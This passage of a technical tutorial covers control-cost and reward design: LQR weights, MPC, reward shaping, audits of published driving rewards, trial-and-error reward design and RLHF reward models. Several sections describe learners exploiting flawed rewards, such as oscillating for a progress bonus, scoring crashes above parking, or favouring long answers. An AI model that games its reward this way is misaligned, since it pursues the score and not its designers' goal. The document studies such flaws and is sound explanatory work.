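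The choice of squares still affects behaviour. If the hourly cost were $|x| + c|u|$ instead, the best plan would remove the whole error in the first hour, however large $c$ is, because spreading out the heating would prolong the discomfort without reducing the total heating. With squares, one change of 2 degrees costs twice as much as two changes of 1 degree, so the controller spreads the heating over several hours.

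The squared terms in the cost occasionally have a physical meaning. *FPGA-based LQG controller and hardware-in-the-loop simulator implementation for nanomechanical systems* (2026) describes a controller for tiny mechanical oscillators, whose energy is quadratic in position and velocity. The controller's default state weights are proportional to that energy, which reduces manual tuning, though the user still has to choose $R$.

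### Solving the one-room problem

The Bellman equation from the first section gives the best rule for the room. Suppose the cost-to-go is $Px^2$ for some number $P$. Then

$$Px^2 = \min_u \left\{ qx^2 + ru^2 + P(x+u)^2 \right\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $2ru + 2P(x+u) = 0$, so

$$u = -Kx, \qquad K = \frac{P}{r+P}.$$

Substituting this back into the equation and dividing by $x^2$ gives

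$$P = q + \frac{rP}{r+P}, \quad\text{or}\quad P^2 - qP - qr = 0.$$

A cost-to-go cannot be negative, so we take the positive root:

$$P = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4qr}}{2}.$$

The *gain* $K$ is the fraction of the error that the controller removes each hour. It lies between 0 and 1 for all positive weights, so the room approaches 20 degrees without passing it. Rearranging the formulas gives $r/q = (1-K)/K^2$, so the gain depends only on the ratio of the two weights. Mirkin proves in *Control Theory* that the same holds for the matrices $Q$ and $R$.

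For larger systems, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the matrix version of the same solution:

$$P = Q + A^\top PA - A^\top PB(R + B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA, \qquad K = (R + B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA.$$

The equation for $P$ is called the Riccati equation, and standard software solves it with one command. The solution stabilises the system only if the inputs can influence every unstable part of the system and every unstable part affects the cost. Hespanha explains in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control* that without the second condition, the cost can be very small while the state grows without bound.

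An engineer uses $Q$ and $R$ only during the design, so the finished machine contains no cost function. *Linear Quadratic Regulator (LQR) State Feedback Design* (Lewis, 1998) includes a diagram in which the computer solves the Riccati equation off-line and the running controller just multiplies the measured state by $K$.

### Bryson's rule

The size of a weight means little without its units. *Model-Based Trailer-Sway Suppression for Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* (2026) gives a reason for each weight in an LQR controller that steers a car towing a trailer. Sway gets 50, the largest weight on any state variable, because it is the failure the controller is meant to prevent. The car's position in its lane gets 25 and its heading gets 20. Steering gets 100 to keep steering demand small.

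If the model uses radians and metres, as is usual, then with these weights one degree of sway adds as much to the cost as 2.5 centimetres of lane error. If the model used degrees instead, the sway weight would have to be about 0.015 to give the same controller. Comparing 50 with 25 therefore does not show which error the controller penalises more heavily.

*Bryson's rule* deals with units by setting each weight to one over the square of the largest acceptable value:

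$$q_i = \frac{1}{(\text{largest acceptable } x_i)^2}, \qquad r_j = \frac{1}{(\text{largest acceptable } u_j)^2}.$$

Each term then equals 1 when its variable reaches the largest acceptable value, whatever the units. For the room, suppose the owner tolerates an error of up to 2 degrees and an input of up to 5 degrees an hour. The rule gives $q = 1/2^2 = 0.25$ and $r = 1/5^2 = 0.04$, so $P$ is about 0.285 and $K$ about 0.88. The table compares this design with two others, with the room starting 2 degrees off target in each case.

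| Tolerated error | Tolerated input | $q$ | $r$ | $K$ | Error after 1, 2 and 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.25, 0.03, 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.61, 0.19, 0.06 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0625 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.25, 0.03, 0.00 |

Halving the tolerated input makes $r$ four times as large, but the gain falls only from 0.88 to 0.69. Doubling both tolerances does not change the gain, because the ratio of the weights stays the same.

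Despite the name, the "largest acceptable values" set only an exchange rate between errors and effort, and the rule does not enforce them as limits. In the second design, when the room is 4 degrees off target, the controller commands a change of 2.8 degrees in an hour, which is more than the 2.5 that the owner said was acceptable.

### Adjusting the weights

Hespanha notes that Bryson's rule usually gives good results but is often just the start of trial and error. The engineer chooses weights, solves for $K$, simulates the system and compares the result with a specification. A typical specification limits the *overshoot* (how far the system passes its target), the *settling time* (how long it takes to get close to the target and stay there) and the demands on the motors. If the design doesn't meet the specification, the engineer changes the weights and tries again. Suppose the specification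 requires the room's error to fall from 2 degrees to below 0.1 within two hours. Only the first design passes, so the engineer of the second would lower $r$.

Lewis works through this for a pendulum balanced on a cart. He first sets the weights on the rod's angle and its rate of change to ten times those on the cart's position and speed, because the main aim is to keep the rod upright. With $R = 0.1$, the slowest part of the response has a time constant of 2.5 seconds, meaning it takes 2.5 seconds to shrink by about two thirds. Cutting $R$ to 0.01 reduces this to 1.3 seconds. Lewis's printed gains imply that, from the starting position he uses, the faster controller initially pushes about a third harder. An engineer would have to check whether the motor can supply that force.

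Sometimes the engineer has to penalise a quantity that nobody cares about for its own sake. Suppose a controller pushes a frictionless cart towards a target, and the cost is a weighted sum of squared position error and squared force. In *Optimization-Based Control*, Murray (2010) finds the same degree of damping for every weight on position. Changing the weight makes the cart faster or slower, but it always overshoots by about 4% of the distance. If the specification allows no overshoot, the engineer can add a penalty on speed. With weights of 1 on position and force, a weight of 2 on squared speed is just enough. Similarly, in a lecture from Automatic Control LTH's *Multivariable Control* (2019), a third round of tuning includes a small penalty on the output's rate of change. That round gives better damping but a more aggressive control signal.

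Errors in the weights can also go unnoticed. Murray sets weights for a hovering jet by treating 1 centimetre of sideways error, 10 centimetres of vertical error and 5 degrees of tilt as equally bad. His notes give the three weights as 100, 1 and $2\pi/9$, or about 0.7. Bryson's rule gives about 1.3 for the third, so the printed weight corresponds to a tolerance of nearly 7 degrees rather than 5. The simulated jet still reaches its target, with a small oscillation and large inputs, and its flight would not reveal the mistake.

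### Why tuned weights need not be preferences

After enough adjustment, the weights may no longer describe anything the designer wants. Fici and Ducard (2026), in *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis*, report every step for a small two-wheeled balancing robot. They chose a tolerance for each variable, applied Bryson's rule, and then multiplied the weights by factors between 0.1 and 250 to prioritise some variables and balance performance against effort. Because only ratios matter, we can convert the final weights back into tolerances while keeping the voltage tolerance at its original 2.5 volts:

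| Variable | Original tolerance | Multiplier | Tolerance implied by the final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1 m | 10 | 0.5 m |
| Speed | 0.2 m/s | 5 | 1.4 m/s |
| Tilt | 10° | 50 | 22° |
| Tilt rate | 90°/s | 0.1 | 4,500°/s |
| Motor voltage | 2.5 V | 250 | 2.5 V |

The weight on tipping speed is low because the resulting controller balances well, not because anyone would accept a balancing robot that tips at 4,500 degrees (more than twelve turns) a second.

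Weights can also compensate for a faulty model. Suppose the owner of the room wants $q = 0.25$ and $r = 0.04$, but the heating unit is twice as strong as in the model, so the true dynamics are $x_{t+1} = x_t + 2u_t$. The gain of 0.88 now overshoots, and an error of 2 degrees becomes −1.5 after an hour and 1.1 after two. With the correct model, the best gain for the owner's cost is 0.48. An engineer who keeps the faulty model can get that gain by raising $r$ to 0.56. The room then behaves as the owner wants, but the weight on effort is fourteen times what the owner's preferences imply.

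*Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) points out that most research on LQR for unknown systems fixes $Q$ and $R$ in advance, but in practice engineers choose them with the machine's dynamics and limits in mind. For example, if they knew that a motor was damaged, they would choose $R$ to discourage its use.

Mirkin tells his students to treat optimisation as a design tool rather than as the goal of control, since no cost function reflects every requirement. He adds that every controller is optimal for some cost function, which is also a reason for caution when inferring weights from behaviour. The weights are still not arbitrary, because a designer can defend them by showing that the controller meets its specification. The specification is usually better evidence of what the designer wants than $Q$ and $R$ are.

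### Model predictive control and hard limits

LQR's formula assumes linear dynamics and unlimited inputs. *Model predictive control* (MPC) needs neither assumption. At each step, the controller plans several actions by minimising a cost over a short horizon, applies only the first, measures the new state and plans again. Computers can now do this more than a hundred times a second for a robot arm, although in 2010 Murray called such constant re-solving impractical without an explicit formula.

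An MPC planner can also treat limits as constraints, separate from the cost. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives the example of a boat crossing a river with as little steering effort as possible. The cost contains only the squared steering angle, and every plan must keep that angle within a fixed maximum.

In the room example, a constraint can be better than a large weight. Suppose the unit cannot change the temperature by more than 2.5 degrees an hour, and the room starts 8 degrees off target. If the weights alone must enforce this limit, the gain can be at most $2.5/8 \approx 0.31$, which requires $r/q$ to be about 7 instead of 0.16. MPC can keep the original weights and add the constraint $|u| \le 2.5$.

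| Hours | Error with a large weight | Error with a hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

The large weight makes the controller respond weakly at every temperature, including those where the limit is irrelevant. It also fails if the room starts 9 degrees off.

In this example, an engineer could get the same result by clipping the LQR controller's output at 2.5. Fici and Ducard clip their robot's voltage at 2.2 volts in this way. But the usual proof that LQR stabilises a system does not cover clipping, so they had to work out separately which positions and speeds the robot could recover from. Clipping also cannot enforce a limit on the state. An arm that must stop before a wall has to start braking early, and a planner that includes the wall as a constraint will make it do so.

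A hard constraint suits a limit that the machine physically cannot cross or that no benefit could justify crossing, while a weight suits something the designer would trade, such as using a little more fuel for a little more comfort. A hard limit on the state can leave the solver with no valid plan, for example when a gust pushes a drone outside its permitted area. Engineers therefore often keep hard limits on inputs, which the controller sets itself, and penalise violations of limits on the state.

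The shape of that penalty determines whether a finite weight can keep the input within its limit. Suppose the ideal input is 3 and the limit is 2. Minimising $(u-3)^2$ plus $w$ times the squared excess over 2 gives $u = 2 + 1/(1+w)$, which is above the limit for every finite $w$. If the penalty is instead $w$ times the unsquared excess, any $w$ of at least 2 gives exactly 2.

### A robot arm with automatically tuned weights

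Engineers increasingly automate the tuning loop with *Bayesian optimisation*. The program tries some weights, scores the resulting behaviour, and fits a statistical model that predicts the score of untried weights and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the weights that look most promising, which keeps the number of experiments small. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that tuned controllers this way on real hardware, and dates the method's use on LQR weights to 2016. It points out that the score is a design choice and should suit the task. A person therefore still has to define the score, but it can measure the behaviour directly.

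Fadini, Ingole and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, applied the method to a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. The arm had to trace a hexagon with 10-centimetre sides in 30 seconds. Its MPC planner planned 50 milliseconds ahead, using a cost made up of squared position error, squared orientation error, squared torque, squared joint speed and penalties for exceeding limits. The program tuned the weights on the first four terms, along with eight gains of a faster feedback loop that corrected the arm between plans. The search ran on a simulated copy of the arm, with 100 initial trials followed by up to 200 chosen by the optimiser, and took just over an hour.

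| Cost term | Default weight | Tuned weight | Change relative to the torque weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error | 100,000 | 41,000 | × 1.1 |
| Orientation error | 0.0001 | 0.000023 | × 0.6 |
| Torque | 0.01 | 0.0037 | × 1 |
| Joint speed | 0.001 | 0.00079 | × 2.1 |
| Exceeding limits | 10 | 10 (not tuned) | × 2.7 |

The average tracking error fell from 2.29 to 1.33 millimetres in simulation and from 3.1 to 2.3 on the real arm. The simulation left out friction and communication delays, which probably explains why the real improvement was smaller. The real arm traced the same hexagon that the program had used for tuning, so the test does not show how well the settings work on other paths.

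In Fadini and colleagues' table, the position weight fell by a factor of only 2.4, although they write that it fell by an order of magnitude. They suggest that overly aggressive tracking causes instability or excessive effort, but the torque weight fell slightly more than the position weight, so position error became a little more important relative to torque. The feedback gains changed far more, with one rising from 1 to 89. Because the search changed weights and gains together, we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the weights.

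The score also has a weakness, because shrinking all the weights would improve it even if the arm moved exactly as before. The score is 80% accumulated planning cost, computed with the weights under test, and 20% solving time. All four weights did shrink during tuning, and the score improved by 91% while the simulated tracking error improved by 42%. The tracking error, measured in millimetres, is the more trustworthy result because the weights can affect it only by changing how the arm moves.

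*PRISM* (2026), which tunes an MPC planner for two robot arms in simulation, avoids this by scoring every trial on collisions, coordination and whether the arms reach the goal, regardless of the planner's weights. The paper reports better performance than manual tuning. However, each trial starts from a random arrangement of robot, object and target, and the program returns the weights with the best single score, so a set of weights could win because its trial started from an easy arrangement. Designers who use this method should retest the best few sets of weights, all from the same new starting arrangements.

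## Writing a reward function for a learning system

An engineer computes an LQR or MPC controller from a model of the machine, so the cost only has to rank the possible plans correctly. A reinforcement-learning program usually has no such model and has to learn what works by trying actions, so its reward must also give it useful feedback before it can do the task. A reward that matches the goal exactly can be almost useless for learning, but changing it to make learning easier can also change the goal.

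### Sparse and dense rewards

A *sparse* reward is zero at almost every step. The simplest gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and without discounting its expected total is the probability of success. In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends rewards whose totals have a plain meaning like this. He also gives the example of a reward of −1 for every step until the goal, as with the heater and the car earlier, where the total measures the time taken.

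If a learner gets a reward of 1 for success and nothing otherwise, every policy it tries earns the same reward until it succeeds by chance, so it can't tell which policies are better. If a task needs 20 correct choices in a row between left and right, a program that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Designers therefore often use a *dense* reward, which gives feedback at most steps, for example whenever a robot gets nearer to its goal. Researchers call adding such rewards *reward shaping*.

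The standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how they expect the agent to achieve it. In Knox's example, a robot on a grid has to reach a goal square. The designer gives 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. This works as long as the designer knows which steps lead to the goal. If someone moves the goal, or the designer has misjudged the route, the reward function penalises the robot for going the right way.

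### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a guess at how good each state is, and adds to the true reward the term

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the state before the step and $s'$ the state after it.

A robot is in a corridor, three steps from its charger. The true reward is 1 on arrival, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is minus the distance to the charger. A step from distance 3 to distance 2 earns a shaping reward of $0.9 \times (-2) + 3 = 1.2$, and a step back from 2 to 3 earns $0.9 \times (-3) + 2 = -0.7$. The table compares the direct route with one that includes a step back.

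| Distances along the route | Shaping reward at each step | Shaping, discounted total | True reward, discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3.00 | 0.81 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3.00 | 0.66 |

The shaping totals agree because the sum telescopes. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain:

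$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential is zero at the charger, so the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0) = 3$ on every route. If the robot never arrives, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero and the total is again 3. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change how the policies rank.

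A plain progress bonus lacks this property. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each step nearer to the charger and nothing for a step away. Going straight to the charger earns a discounted total of 3.52, including the reward for arriving. Moving back and forth between distances 3 and 2 forever earns $1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = 5.26$, so the best policy never reaches the charger. In open space, an agent can also go in circles, collecting the bonus on the half of each circle that brings it nearer. Potential-based shaping prevents this by subtracting reward for every step away.

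The guarantee requires the potential to be zero in every state where a run can end. If the designer had used 10 minus the distance, and the robot could end its run by falling down a stairwell two steps from the charger, falling on its first move would leave it with $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$ points of potential that nothing cancels. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may change during training, but the terms cancel only if both appearances of a state in the sum use the value it had when the agent reached it. Many current methods revise the shaping as the program learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of adaptive methods and examines when the guarantee holds in modern systems, which often relearn from stored experience or rescale their rewards.

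The ideal potential is the optimal value function $V^*$. If nothing is random, the Bellman equation makes the shaped reward $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$ zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so a learner could recognise the best action after a single step. A designer who knew $V^*$ would not need a learner, so in practice the potential is a guess at $V^*$. A poor guess can slow learning but does not change the best policy. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the learner's value estimates at $\Phi$. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto recommend giving hints through these initial estimates or through the learner's initial policy.

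In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) wants a designed reward to preserve the best policy, be readable by a person and speed up learning. Shaping the reward with a potential function guarantees only the first.

### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Few designers use the safe form. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For ten of these they worked out the full reward function, usually by writing to the researchers who designed it. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward is faulty, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

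| Check | Sign of trouble | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy survives | 13 of 19 clearly use shaping, 2 more arguably do |
| Wrong order | A run that people agree is worse gets a higher score | 7 of 9 score a crash above staying parked |
| Wrong risk tolerance | Driving outscores staying parked at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 |
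| Loopholes | The program learns bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | Nothing in the reward measures, say, passenger comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same damage, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until one learner behaves well | All 8 that described their process |
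| Incomplete description | The publication omits the reward, ending conditions, discount or step length | 9 of 10 |

Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping, and none of them kept the shaping separate from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. One penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Another, for a racing game, penalised distance from the centre of the track. Its designers reported that the cars stayed in the centre even where that was not the best line, which is the mild loophole in the table.

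A legitimate term can do the same harm, since a penalty for using fuel discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues defend the fuel term because the designer really does want to save fuel. If the weights are right, an optimiser will sacrifice another outcome to save fuel only when the exchange is worthwhile. Staying in the centre of the lane, however, has no value of its own, so an optimiser can increase that term while making the drive worse overall.

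A designer can check how a reward function orders outcomes by adding up the reward for a few imagined runs. The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. By Knox and colleagues' account, it subtracts 2 points for moving fully into the opposite lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage, which is equal to the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A car that accelerates to 60 km/h and crashes in the opposite lane halfway along a one-kilometre route scores 501, while a car that stays parked scores 0.

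A completed drive scores 1,003, so a perfect driver would still avoid the crash. The wrong order matters for a program that cannot yet drive safely, because it would score higher by setting off and crashing than by not setting off.

### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

Passing the order check is not enough, because driving is a gamble between arriving and crashing. Let $G_s$, $G_0$ and $G_c$ be the returns for arriving safely, staying put and crashing. If a fraction $q$ of trips end in a crash, driving and staying put have equal expected returns when $(1-q)G_s + qG_c = G_0$, which gives

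$$q = \frac{G_s - G_0}{G_s - G_c}.$$

The reward favours driving at any crash rate below the break-even point. Under the continuity axiom, such a point must exist, and calculating it can show that a collision penalty is less severe than it looks.

One of the two rewards that passed the order check came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing road junctions. The reward is −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so it scores 0.8. A crash halfway across scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Crossing and waiting have the same expected score when the crash rate is $1.8/10.9 = 0.165$, or about one crossing in six. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long and a crash happens halfway, that is about one collision for every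 110 metres driven.

The break-even crash rate depends on the time limit as well as the collision penalty. In scenes where something blocks the car's view, the limit is 60 seconds, so waiting scores −3. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the break-even rate more than doubles, to 35%. To lower the rate to one in a million with the 20-second limit, the designer would need a collision penalty of about 1.8 million instead of 10.

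The strictest of the nine rewards breaks even at about one kilometre per collision. (The paper misprints the crash score behind this figure, but the reward's formula gives the same result.) Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 travel about 2,000 times as far between collisions. The comparison is rough, because they multiplied the crash rate of that age group by 37 to allow for alcohol, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. But even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten, every reward meant for ordinary roads would still break even at a higher collision rate than that of the drunk teenagers.

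Designers keep the penalty low because, with a high penalty, a program that still crashes often would learn, correctly, that it should not move, and would then get no practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value. Some learning algorithms also clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so a penalty of 1.8 million would count no more than the reward of 1 for arriving.

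Progress is also hard to score. An obvious measure is the share of the route completed. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50% progress, but most commuters would prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose combining terms with different units by pricing each outcome in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million. On that scale, a trip worth $20 to a passenger breaks even at a 1 in 580,000 risk of death. Other outcomes are harder to price, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late.

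### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

People usually design reward functions by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. Designers train a program, watch how it behaves, adjust the reward and repeat, so the final reward may suit one learning algorithm and its settings rather than the task.

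To test this, Booth and colleagues used a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function for the game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true goal corresponds to a reward of 1 for both combinations without hunger and 0 for the others.

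Researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent not hungry. They then changed a setting and ranked the functions again. In a separate test, they compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions written by people. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

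| What changed between the rankings | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A reward function's rank under one setting therefore barely predicts its rank under another. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so some of the disagreement comes from changing the problem rather than the learner. But changing the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience moves the learner's estimates, cannot change the best policy, and the rankings agreed just as little across learning rates. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise, because each rank is based on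 only ten training runs.

Booth and colleagues reran the most extreme cases to check that they were not flukes. In a million steps of training, one reward function had produced 232,055 steps without hunger under the DDQN algorithm and 107 under A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was smaller, as expected for a case chosen for being extreme, but DDQN's average was still about nine times A2C's.

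These results make it hard to compare algorithms fairly. If researchers tune a reward for their own method and then run a rival on the same reward, the rival may lose only because nobody tuned the reward for it. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the task and another as a setting of the learning algorithm. Each method can then train on its own reward, and researchers can judge both methods by the reward that states the task.

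### Scoring moments instead of totals

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for the same game. The participants came from four US research universities, and most were doctoral students, though a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and they talked aloud while they worked. The designers of the ten best agents each received a $10 bonus.

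Any of the available algorithms would have worked with the true goal as the reward, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. The best policy under the final reward function achieved the goal in 83% of cases when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but in only 47% when they were in the corners farthest apart.

The most common cause was misunderstanding how the learning system uses the numbers. While thinking aloud, 83% of the participants rated how good each situation was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant, who judged thirst worse than hunger, gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both, which is sensible as a ranking of individual moments.

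But the agent maximises the total reward. As a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps from the water and thirst returns exactly ten steps after the agent leaves the water. A round trip earns 0.3 for each of the nine steps out, 1 for eating, and −1 for each of the nine steps back, when the agent is hungry and thirsty, for a total of −5.3. Staying at the water for the same 19 steps earns 0.3 per step, or 5.7 in total. The best policy is to keep drinking and never eat, as Booth and colleagues found. If the reward were the true goal, the trip would earn 1 and staying would earn 0.

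Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards, meaning that each had tried and discarded a reward function that did clearly better than their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is loose, since a difference of 20,000 steps in a million counted as "clearly better" and a discarded function could pass under any of the three algorithms. The failure to state the task is better established, because they found it by computing near-optimal policies directly, so a learning algorithm could not have caused it.

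### Learning the reward from comparisons

Nobody can write down a set of numbers that captures what makes an answer helpful. For such goals, developers fit the reward to people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the best-known method of this kind for language models, people see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers train a *reward model*, typically a language model adapted to output a single number, to give the chosen answers higher scores. They then train the language model itself to produce answers that score highly.

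The link between scores and choices is usually the *Bradley–Terry* formula. The probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To fit the model, a program adjusts the scores to minimise the sum of $-\log P$ over the choices people made, which makes those choices as probable as possible. If people prefer $A$ to $B$ in 80 comparisons out of 100, the best fit for that pair is $P = 0.8$, a gap of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

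Knox remarks that RLHF does not produce a reward function in the usual sense. A person judges a complete answer and the model gives it one score. Since there is nothing to add up over time, the score is closer to a utility, as defined at the start.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) explains where the formula comes from. Each person has a utility for each answer. A random error shifts each utility when the person chooses, and they pick whichever answer then looks better. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the difference between two of them follows the logistic curve in the formula. Fitting one set of scores to everyone's choices also assumes that everyone shares a single scale.

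A designer can test these assumptions. They imply that the gap between $A$ and $C$ equals the gap between $A$ and $B$ plus the gap between $B$ and $C$, so the odds multiply. If people prefer $A$ to $B$ by 4 to 1 and $B$ to $C$ by 2 to 1, they should prefer $A$ to $C$ by 8 to 1, or 89% of the time. A very different figure in new comparisons would show that the model is wrong for those answers.

The errors also may not be independent. If most people comparing answers tend to overrate long ones, collecting more comparisons will not average the error away, and the reward model will learn to score answers higher for being long.

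Even when a reward model fits people's choices perfectly, its scores measure how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Suppose 99% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, but only 60% notice dangerous medical advice in one answer and prefer the other. The score gaps are 4.6 and 0.4, so the spelling mistake counts eleven times as much. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the gaps come from choices between gambles and do reflect how much is at stake. An optimiser that maximises an average score uses both kinds of gap in the same way.

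### When no single score fits

People who disagree cause a further difficulty, even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers as follows:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer $A$ to $B$, two prefer $B$ to $C$, and two prefer $C$ to $A$. To match these proportions, the gaps $r(A) - r(B)$, $r(B) - r(C)$ and $r(C) - r(A)$ would each have to be $\ln 2$, for a sum of about 2.08. But these gaps always sum to zero, so no scores can match all three proportions. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance for each answer in every comparison. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered such cycles in voting.

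Dong and colleagues add that a cycle causes trouble only if the reward model represents the answers differently. A reward model turns each answer into a list of features and computes the score from those, so two answers with the same features get the same score, even if people prefer one of them. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's excess error is exactly the sum of a part due to giving different answers the same features and a part due to preferences that no scores can fit. Under a mild assumption, a richer set of features reduces their lower bound on the first part and raises their lower bound on the second. In experiments with synthetic data and three real sets of preferences, including ratings of jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

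A reward model with more features can ignore the extra ones, so with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, adding features cannot make the best achievable fit worse. An optimum in the middle therefore probably reflects limited data or the way the model was fitted, and it does not imply that developers should give reward models less information. No amount of data or computing power removes the cycle, however. Dong and colleagues extend their result to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so skipping the reward model does not help either.

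### Rewards written by language models

A designer can use a language model to write the reward function as code instead of collecting judgements. In EUREKA, a system from the chip company NVIDIA, the language model takes the simulator's source code and generates a batch of reward functions. The system trains an agent on each, measures the results and has the language model improve the most promising candidate. A person still has to supply the measure of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system that aims to remove that step. LEARN-Opt starts from a written description of the machine and the task. The language model generates measures of success, and the system selects the best candidate by a vote among three programs built from those measures.

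Cardenoso and Caarls ran each system ten times on five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, making a four-legged robot run and opening a cabinet with a robot arm. They then trained new agents on each final reward function and compared them with agents trained on the simulator's default reward.

On average over the ten runs, both systems did worse than the default on all five tasks. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards beat the default on three of the tasks. That result is probably too high, because the same four training runs were used to choose the best reward and to score it. Choosing it also required a human-written measure of success, which LEARN-Opt was meant to make unnecessary. The language model was GPT-4.1 nano, which is small and cheap, so the averages are weak evidence of what stronger models could do.

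Both systems choose a reward for its effect on one learning algorithm, the practice Booth and colleagues warn about. This does no harm if the designer only wants a good policy and discards the reward afterwards. But the designer should not use the winning reward code to state the task or to compare other algorithms.

### Rewards from automatic checks

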